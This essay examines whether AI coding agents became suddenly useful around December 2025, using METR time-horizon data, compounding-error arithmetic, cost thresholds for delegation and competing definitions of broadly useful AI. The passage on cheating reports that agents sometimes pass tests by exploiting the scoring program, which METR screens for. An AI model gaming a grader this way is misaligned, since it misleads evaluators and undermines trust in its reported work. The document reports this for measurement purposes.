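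Many programmers nevertheless describe a sudden change. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also led AI development at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" and that people should expect a "decade of agents". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. In a February post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He credited the models' higher quality, their tenacity and their ability to stay coherent over long tasks.

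The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports that Karpathy asked an agent in plain English for a dashboard to analyse video. The agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. Karpathy said the project would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

Others gave similar accounts. LeadDev reported that Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, called the model releases of November and December "the tipping point". *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer of almost four decades who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, without realising they would be the last. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, started with simple programs for collecting data about YouTube videos and, according to Willison, worked up to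 porting scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, to another programming language. Willison also lists a change proposed by Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, that made the main operations of the company's template software 53% faster.

These witnesses are all programmers who write about their work in public, and some had read one another (*November Inflection* quotes Willison), so they are not a random sample. They also differ on which models were responsible. In January, Willison credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the introduction to his collected posts on the subject names GPT-5.1 instead. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* gives a less dramatic account, describing two big improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and one around the turn of the year. The writer's rough estimate is that agents helped with 20% of his coding in August and about 60% after the second improvement.

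In October Karpathy said that the earlier agents did not work, but in November they were doing a fifth of his coding. That was a quarter of the share that the stronger agents did in December. In *An AI Odyssey*, the corresponding ratio was a third. Both ratios are much larger than the effects of the forerunners in Yudkowsky's examples, and they fit Christiano's expectation that people will use weaker versions first. But the share of coding is only a rough measure of value, since the weaker agents probably got the easiest parts.

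Premise 3 looks wrong for programming, because AI developers added agency over many releases and people paid for poor agents before good ones existed. Yet some programmers experienced the jump in usefulness that premise 4 predicts. Willison reconciled the two in January, writing that the models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Usefulness can therefore jump when models cross a threshold, even if no ingredient arrives suddenly.

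The agents that crossed this line still lacked some of what the critics of premise 1 had asked for. In January, Karpathy warned that anyone whose code matters should watch them "like a hawk". He complained that they build on wrong assumptions without checking them, don't ask when they are confused, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. These are failures of judgement, and persistence can make them worse, because an agent that keeps working will build more on a bad assumption. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a later talk in which he remembered the period more favourably, saying he could not recall when he had last corrected an agent and had come to trust it more and more.

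A programmer who trusts an agent too much will often find out within minutes, when the code fails to run, while a manager who hands over a marketing plan may not find out until the campaign has failed. Even if agents outside programming improve at the same rate, people will need longer to learn how far to trust them, so a sudden change like the one programmers reported in December 2025 is less likely.

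## How task length and reliability turn gradual gains into sudden usefulness

A long job fails if any one step goes wrong and isn't corrected, so a modest fall in the error rate can turn a job that agents nearly always fail into one they usually finish. This can produce a jump like the one programmers noticed in December 2025. How sudden the change feels depends on how long the job is, whether the agent's failures are spread evenly or cluster in certain tasks, and how much effort it takes to check the work.

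### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind METR's figures. The 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Working out the rules for converting a data file from a few examples and writing a program to apply them takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

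The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit an S-curve to the results:

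chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6. The function σ reaches 80% when its input is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings below h. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured.

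A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and METR timed people who were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Agents usually finish several times faster than that. Experienced employees can also be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

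### The values from 2023 to 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows below come from METR (2026), and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
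| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

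On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from bending too far to match a few data points. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth, and the first five values predate it. METR had first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 instead of 5.3.

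The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at just five of those. When a model solves most of these long tasks, it leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR therefore treats any value above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in the newest results seriously. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

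The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon estimate, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for people's failed attempts and uncertainty in their times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The possibility that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

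The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2024, it has been 89 days on METR's January suite, compared with 109 days on the old one.

Equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Lee puts o1's time horizon at 40 minutes. Some of the speed-up on METR's chart in that period may come from measuring progress in human task time. That can't explain all of it, because the ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up in 2024.

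### Small errors over many steps

An n-step job succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody repairs failed steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Between the second row and the third, the success rate on single steps improves by less than one percentage point, but success on the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%.

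The percentages repeat along the diagonals because, when errors are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−n × error rate), which depends only on the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job an agent can do at a given success rate. So a time horizon that doubles every four months corresponds to an error rate that halves every four months, which is steady progress.

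If the error rate starts at 2.5% per step and halves three times in a year, success on the 100-step job rises from 8% to 28%, then 53%, then 73%. Over the same year, success on a ten-step job rises from 78% to 97%. The person with the long job would say that agents started working that year, while the person with the short job would say that they became a bit more dependable.

Agents can also fix their own mistakes, and then only the unfixed ones make a task fail. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it finishes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. Learning to fix mistakes can therefore raise the success rate as much as making a tenth as many.

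Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs by two models. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from late 2023, 12 happened because the model repeated an action that didn't work. The same mistake caused only 2 of o1's 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

An agent can recover only from reversible mistakes. A programmer can fix code that crashes and run it again, but an office worker who emails the wrong customer can't unsend the message. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that very few of the test's tasks punish mistakes, one of several unrealistic features it lists, all of which METR acknowledges. The formula pⁿ will therefore describe some office work better than it describes coding, and an agent with a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks may have a much shorter one where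 errors are permanent.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about the same arithmetic before anyone measured time horizons. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, and the score rose sharply only once the model was large enough.

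Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. A sum is marked right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets 3% of the answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 90% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, which were all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt.

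Their explanation does not cover every case. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), measured models by how well they predict text. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even under smoother scoring, so some abilities may really appear only once a model predicts text well enough.

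For usefulness, though, the sudden jump that appears under strict scoring is often what matters. A bookkeeper can't use an invoice total with four of its five digits correct, and would count it as wrong, just as strict scoring does. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect that researchers can see a threshold coming by watching partial scores, but the change is just as abrupt for a buyer who needs the whole answer.

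### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied compounding to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

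The chance of success is 80% when t ÷ h equals ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

Ord's curve is steeper than the one METR fits. For a model with a four-hour horizon, the two give:

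| Length of task | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% |

METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its older task suite. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model again predicts too long an 80% horizon, at 44 minutes.

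Noise could explain much of the gap between the predicted and measured values for Opus 4.5. The lower end of the interval around its 50% horizon was 110 minutes, which would give a prediction of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27. But Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of between a quarter and a sixth across many models, and noise would not shift all of them in the same direction.

A better explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. Suppose an agent's half-life is 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. Ord's rule holds exactly for each kind of task, but across the mixture the agent's 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is only 40 minutes, compared with the 58 minutes the rule predicts. This happens because the agent often fails the harder tasks even when they are short, while most of its successes on long tasks come from the easier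 ones.

METR's data look like such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those, its overall success rate was 50%. An employer who let it try each job three times and kept any correct result would get 62.5% of the jobs done. If every attempt at every job had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would complete 87.5% of them.

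When failures are concentrated in certain jobs, retrying helps less, but the agent can be easier to employ. A manager who learns which third of the jobs always succeed can delegate those and keep the rest. If failures were random, experience wouldn't help the manager choose. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, so an agent may become useful for some jobs long before it succeeds at 80% of all jobs of that length.

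For the manager who can't tell the jobs apart, a flatter curve makes the change more gradual. If horizons double every four months, success on a job of fixed length rises from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on Ord's curve, 18 months with METR's average slope, and 27 months with the slope implied by Opus 4.5's original values. A change that takes a year may feel sudden to a firm that reviews its tools every two years, but 27 months is an ordinary length for a technology rollout.

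### When handing over a job pays

Whether 50% or 80% is good enough depends on costs. Suppose a person charges H to do a job, the AI costs A, and a reviewer who catches every failure costs R. If the AI fails, the person does the job from scratch. With success rate p, the expected cost of handing over is:

A + R + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H when:

p > (A + R) ÷ H

Suppose an AI attempt at a task costs $10, reviewing it costs $100, and having a person do the task costs $400. Using the AI saves money on average if it succeeds more than 27.5% of the time, so an agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using if its failures are cheap to detect. If review costs $300, the agent must succeed more than 77.5% of the time. Cutting the AI's price from $10 to $1 would lower either threshold by only about two points, so when review is expensive, reducing its cost helps far more than reducing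 the price of the AI.

Real reviewers miss things. Let c be the share of failures the reviewer catches and D the damage from one that slips through. Then handing over pays when:

1 − p < (H − A − R) ÷ (c × H + (1 − c) × D)

If a $100 review catches nine in ten failures and each missed failure causes $10,000 in damage, the required success rate rises from 27.5% to 78.7%. This assumes that the person never makes such mistakes. If people also make them, the required rate is lower.

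At these prices, it becomes cheaper for the firm to stop reviewing jobs once the agent succeeds 98.8% of the time. At that point, the total cost per job is about $126 with or without review, so stopping causes no jump in total cost. But it cuts spending on human time from about $104 per job to zero, so employment can change abruptly.

The last column converts these success rates into dates using METR's average slope and a four-month doubling time. It counts from the month when the model's 50% horizon equals the length of the job.

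| Situation | Success rate needed | When the firm acts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 review catches every failure | 27.5% | 6 months before |
| $300 review catches every failure | 77.5% | 8 months after |
| $100 review misses one failure in ten, at $10,000 each | 78.7% | 9 months after |
| The same firm drops the review | 98.8% | 30 months after |

The last date is the least certain, because METR has too few tasks to measure reliability near 99%. Even so, under one smooth trend, firms make decisions three years apart about jobs of the same length. They will reach their thresholds at the same time only if their costs are similar, as they may be among programmers who all check code by running tests.

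Crossing a threshold also brings little benefit at first, because savings grow gradually from zero even though the firm switches all at once. In the simplest case, with a perfect $100 review, a firm that hands over a $400 job saves an average of $10 at a 30% success rate, $90 at 50%, and $210 at 80%. If switching costs money, the firm will wait until the savings are large enough to cover that cost, so the first benefit it sees will be larger.

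### Cheating, judgement and ordinary work

All these calculations take the success rate as known, but METR's own rate depends on what counts as success. Agents sometimes get a passing mark by exploiting the scoring program, so METR searches its runs for cheating and has people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, the treatment of cheating affected the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol so much that METR gave three different horizons and called none of them robust. For example, if a hypothetical agent solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which is the figure an employer would normally want. The rate is 70% if cheating counts as success and 57% if METR discards the cheating runs.

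*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of longer and more open-ended tests that METR published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These two tasks cover only a small part of judgement, but a longer time horizon in coding evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement.

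Progress on messy work may simply lag behind progress on tidier work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. At any given task length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. If the horizon on messy work were an eighth as long as on tidy work, it would be three doublings behind, which is a year at the recent pace.

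Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is widening. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that real tasks are messier and the horizons on them are far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to those rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October.

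That is far below 16 hours, but the two figures may measure task length differently. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the same ratio would turn 2 hours 13 minutes into between 11 and 40 hours. The growth rate, a doubling about every five months, is also close to METR's trend.

Naam's case is stronger at 80% success, where he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The same reconstruction supports this finding, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16. Those lengths are well outside the range of the two data points, so the exact values mean little. But the agents did improve more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattens the curve. The change at OpenAI that year would have been obvious to a firm that can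 tolerate frequent failures, but might have been barely noticeable to one that can't.

### When agents might do a day's work reliably

Forecasts based on the 50% horizon have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

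Predicting when an agent will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time also requires guessing the slope of the curve. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 50% horizon has to reach 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6 and doubling every four months, that would have happened around September 2026. If the ratio is closer to one in eleven, as in METR's original figures for Opus 4.5, the date moves to January 2027, or to October 2027 if the doubling time is also the older seven months. These dates are for clean software tasks, with length measured by how long they take people new to them. The same calculation using OpenAI's October figures, which have a flatter curve and a five-month doubling time, gives late 2028 for the company's own research work.

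## What "broadly economically useful" could mean

Broad economic usefulness is the ability to do a large share of paid work across many occupations, at a quality and cost that buyers accept. An agent could reliably finish a day's software work and still be of little use to a hospital or a law firm. Researchers and forecasters have published several criteria for something like broad usefulness, and a system could meet some of them decades before others.

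### Ability, acceptance, earnings and output

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he first required AI programs to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He then required only the capability to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone does so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. He measured progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. The sample jobs in Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) include dishwasher and roofer's helper, so automating office work alone would not be enough.

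OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This too is a test of ability in principle, since a system could qualify before any employer had used it. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) notes that the principles OpenAI published in April put less weight on the term than the charter did.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "general AI system" will arrive. Its criteria also concern ability, but none requires the system to do a job. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question, lists four tasks that a single system must complete. It must hold a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a large Ferrari model kit from instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming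 problems on the first attempt.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of experts and experienced forecasters, uses a stricter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also be on sale, which brings the definition closer to what buyers accept, though nobody has to buy it. None of these definitions is based on finished work that clients accepted and paid for.

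The choice of definition probably affects the forecasts strongly. The median forecast from the Institute's experts was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Metaculus forecasters expected their system in September 2032, according to a March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Different people made the two forecasts, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. But one person could consistently make both forecasts by expecting AI to pass exams and build a model car 18 years before it outperforms most lawyers, accountants and managers.

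Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, would look at earnings instead. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes his "modern Turing test", in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising an original product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* gives a slightly harder target of $1 million in profit. In June 2023 Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he was still watching for an AI to pass, and now asked whether one could do so legally.

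Hackaday objected that most people would fail this test too. An agent could also pass by luck. A gambler who starts with $100,000 and places fair bets until he has $1 million or nothing will succeed 10% of the time, because fair bets don't change his expected balance. Suleyman's question, as Agarwal quotes it, doesn't set a deadline, and a fund that returned 7% a year would turn $100,000 into $1 million in about 34 years. A pass would therefore be good evidence only if the agent had to build the business itself, in a limited time, and could do it repeatedly.

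The last group of criteria concerns the economy as a whole. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the funder Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He named no growth rate, though readers may take the definition as a threshold for economic growth. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

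Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in several ways. One is to be able to do, "unaided" and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's wages in 2016. This condition concerns what AI is able to do, so a system could meet it before economic output had changed at all.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines the term by observed economic impact, chiefly productivity growth. The essay notes that even electricity and computers never pushed trend growth in output per person above 3% a year in the leading economy. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a group of forecasters, mentions a different sign, the first year the world uses 30% more energy than in any earlier year. It also warns that economic impact will probably lag behind the most advanced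 capabilities, so someone worried about dangerous AI would get the signal late.

### Breadth, depth, quality and cost

Breadth is the number of occupations in which a system is useful, and depth is how much of each job it can do. Quality and cost are usually relative to a human worker. The criteria set very different requirements for each:

| Criterion | Breadth | Depth | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
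| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Better than humans | Not stated |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs that people ordinarily do | Whole jobs | Acceptable | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90% of non-physical tasks | Above the 90th percentile | Up to five times human labour |
| Karnofsky's wage clause | Most full-time jobs or over half of wages | Not stated | Not stated | About the same as a human |
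| Metaculus | Four tasks | No jobs included | A set score or standard for each task | Not stated |
| Suleyman's test | One online business | The whole business | A tenfold return | Limited by the starting money |

A system that did all office work superbly would meet the Institute's definition, but it would fail Metaculus's if it couldn't assemble the model car. Another system might complete all four Metaculus tasks but fail the Institute's definition because it cost 50 times as much as a lawyer.

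Small changes of wording matter too. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average, while the copy from March 2026 requires only the average. If an exam had ten subjects, a system could score 95% in nine and 45% in the tenth and still average 90%. The minimum in every subject makes the exam a test of breadth. A footnote in the Institute's survey sets the bar at "top human performance". A system at the 95th percentile would miss that bar but clear the one in the main text. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* observes that people can dispute both which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

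A criterion based on wages also needs a fixed date. Suppose two occupations each account for half of all wages, and AI takes over one of them. All wages now come from the other, where AI does nothing, so measured by current wages AI does none of the work, even though it does half of what people used to be paid for. Karnofsky avoids this by using the jobs of 2016. The Institute compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025, so its standard doesn't rise if AI makes professionals better.

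### Ten occupations

Two AI systems that differ in breadth and depth can do the same share of an economy's work but have very different effects. In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 equally paid workers are split evenly among ten occupations. System A does all the work of one occupation, while System B does a tenth of the work in every occupation. Both do 10% of the economy's work, and for simplicity both are free and need no supervision.

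Employers could use A to replace all 100 workers in its occupation. B can't do anyone's whole job, but some people may still lose theirs. Because B saves a tenth of each bookkeeper's time, a company with ten bookkeepers could manage with nine, though a company with only one would still need her.

The effect on output depends on what buyers want. Suppose they need the ten products in equal amounts. With B, each unit takes 10% less work, so every occupation can immediately make 11% more (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). With A, output doesn't rise at first, because extra units of one product are useless without the other nine. It rises only as the 100 displaced workers move into other occupations. Once they have spread out evenly, each of the other nine occupations has about 111 workers and output is 11% higher, the same gain as with B.

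| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work covered | 10% | 10% |
| Workers whose whole job it can do | 100 | 0 |
| Rise in output before anyone changes occupation | 0% | 11% |
| Rise in output after displaced workers retrain | 11% | 11% |

If buyers would take much more of a single product, A has the greater potential. Its owner can make ten times as much of that product by running more copies. B can't raise any occupation's output by more than 11% unless more people join it, because people still do nine tenths of the work. The two systems also affect workers' bargaining power differently, since B's users still have labour to sell. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Turing Trap* argues that who gains from AI depends on whether it mainly augments labour or replaces it.

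Now suppose both systems improve until A can do six of the ten occupations completely and B can do 60% of every job. Each covers 60% of all work. By Nilsson's measure, A has reached 60% and B is still at zero, because there is no job it can do completely. If both work without direction and outperform humans at what they do, A meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, but B meets it only if "most work" means most tasks rather than most jobs. Neither meets the Institute's definition, even if all ten occupations are office jobs, because A can't do four of them and B can do less than 90% of each.

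The same ambiguity affects actual estimates. The Gradient quotes a finding by OpenAI's economists that 19% of jobs have at least half of their tasks "exposed" to GPT-4 and software built on it. This can be read as a large effect or a small one, since the other 81% of jobs fall below that threshold. The figure also doesn't show how many whole jobs GPT-4 could do, because a task can be exposed without being automated.

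### Where the criteria give different answers

Suppose an AI is better than any human at software and no better than current models at anything else. It isn't broad enough to meet the Institute's definition or the one in OpenAI's charter, and Nilsson would credit it only with programming jobs. It might pass Suleyman's test if he accepted an app in place of a manufactured product. It could also count as transformative, because Karnofsky deliberately allowed for systems that are superhuman in only a few areas. One of his examples is AI that reads scientific papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system can therefore transform the economy without being broadly useful in the sense of doing many people's jobs.

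Suppose instead that a system is useful everywhere but needs constant review. It drafts any piece of work within minutes, and a person then spends 40% of the old working time checking and correcting the draft. Each worker could produce 2.5 times as much. If that happened across the economy within a decade, growth would far exceed The Gradient's 3%. Yet the system wouldn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter because it isn't "highly autonomous", and it wouldn't satisfy Karnofsky's wage clause because it doesn't work unaided.

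The Institute's definition doesn't mention supervision, and its cost limit covers only running the model. If the AI does a $100 task for $5 but a reviewer charges $110 to check it, the system is well within the limit, yet the buyer pays $115 for work a human would do for $100. Even without review, the limit would allow a system that costs $400 to run on the same task. Some buyers might pay that for speed or better work, but most would keep the human. AGI, by this definition, could exist for years before most employers found it worth using.

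Spreadsheets show that a technology can spread widely without doing anyone's job. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Changing one figure in a paper budget meant recalculating every total that depended on it, while a spreadsheet updates them all at once. Banks, shops, schools and laboratories came to rely on spreadsheets. But a spreadsheet has no agency, because it calculates the formulas its user has entered and doesn't decide what to do next. It fails every criterion in the first table and, like system B, is broad but shallow.

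In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Ernest Davis argues that human-level ability may be irrelevant to predicting how useful a technology will be, since technology often transforms the whole process. The spreadsheet transformed budgeting by letting a manager try out 20 versions of a budget in an afternoon, which would have been too much work with a pencil. Dishwasher is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, but the machine of that name washes plates in a way no person would, and somebody else has to load it. Both inventions could score zero on a test made up of existing jobs.

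### Which criteria require agency

The definition in OpenAI's charter requires agency if "highly autonomous" means able to work without direction, not just permitted to. Karnofsky's wage clause also requires it, because of the word "unaided". Suleyman's test does too, because the AI has to take a business through every stage from idea to sale. The Metaculus question uses "autonomously" only for assembling the model car, so it requires agency for one physical project but not for paid work.

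Nilsson's test doesn't settle whether a system needs agency. Most jobs involve deciding what to do next, so in practice a system would need agency to pass for most of them. But a camera and a billing program can replace the toll collectors on a motorway, and neither has agency. A newer, related test would be harder to pass without it. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes giving an AI computer-based work tasks that last several days, which it could hardly finish without keeping track of its goal.

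The Institute's definition also doesn't require agency, because it counts tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks, nine of which are analysis or writing, while the tenth is deciding what to do next and combining the results. A model with no agency could meet the 90% requirement by doing the first nine whenever someone asked, with a person still in charge of every project. Criteria based on total output are even less restrictive, since they would count growth from a better spreadsheet as readily as growth from an artificial employee.

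The choice of definition affects what a forecaster means by predicting that agency will make AI broadly useful. Under OpenAI's charter, the prediction is partly true by definition, because a system without agency can't qualify however much work it does. If usefulness is measured by output, the prediction could be false. Agents might change output little, or models without much agency might raise it a great deal because people reorganise their work around them, as they did around the spreadsheet.

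## How AI agents perform on paid work

In the autumn of 2025, two research teams tested AI systems on the kind of work people do for pay and got very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, published about a month later, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. Most of the gap seems to come from the kind of work each team chose.

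### Who set the work and who judged it

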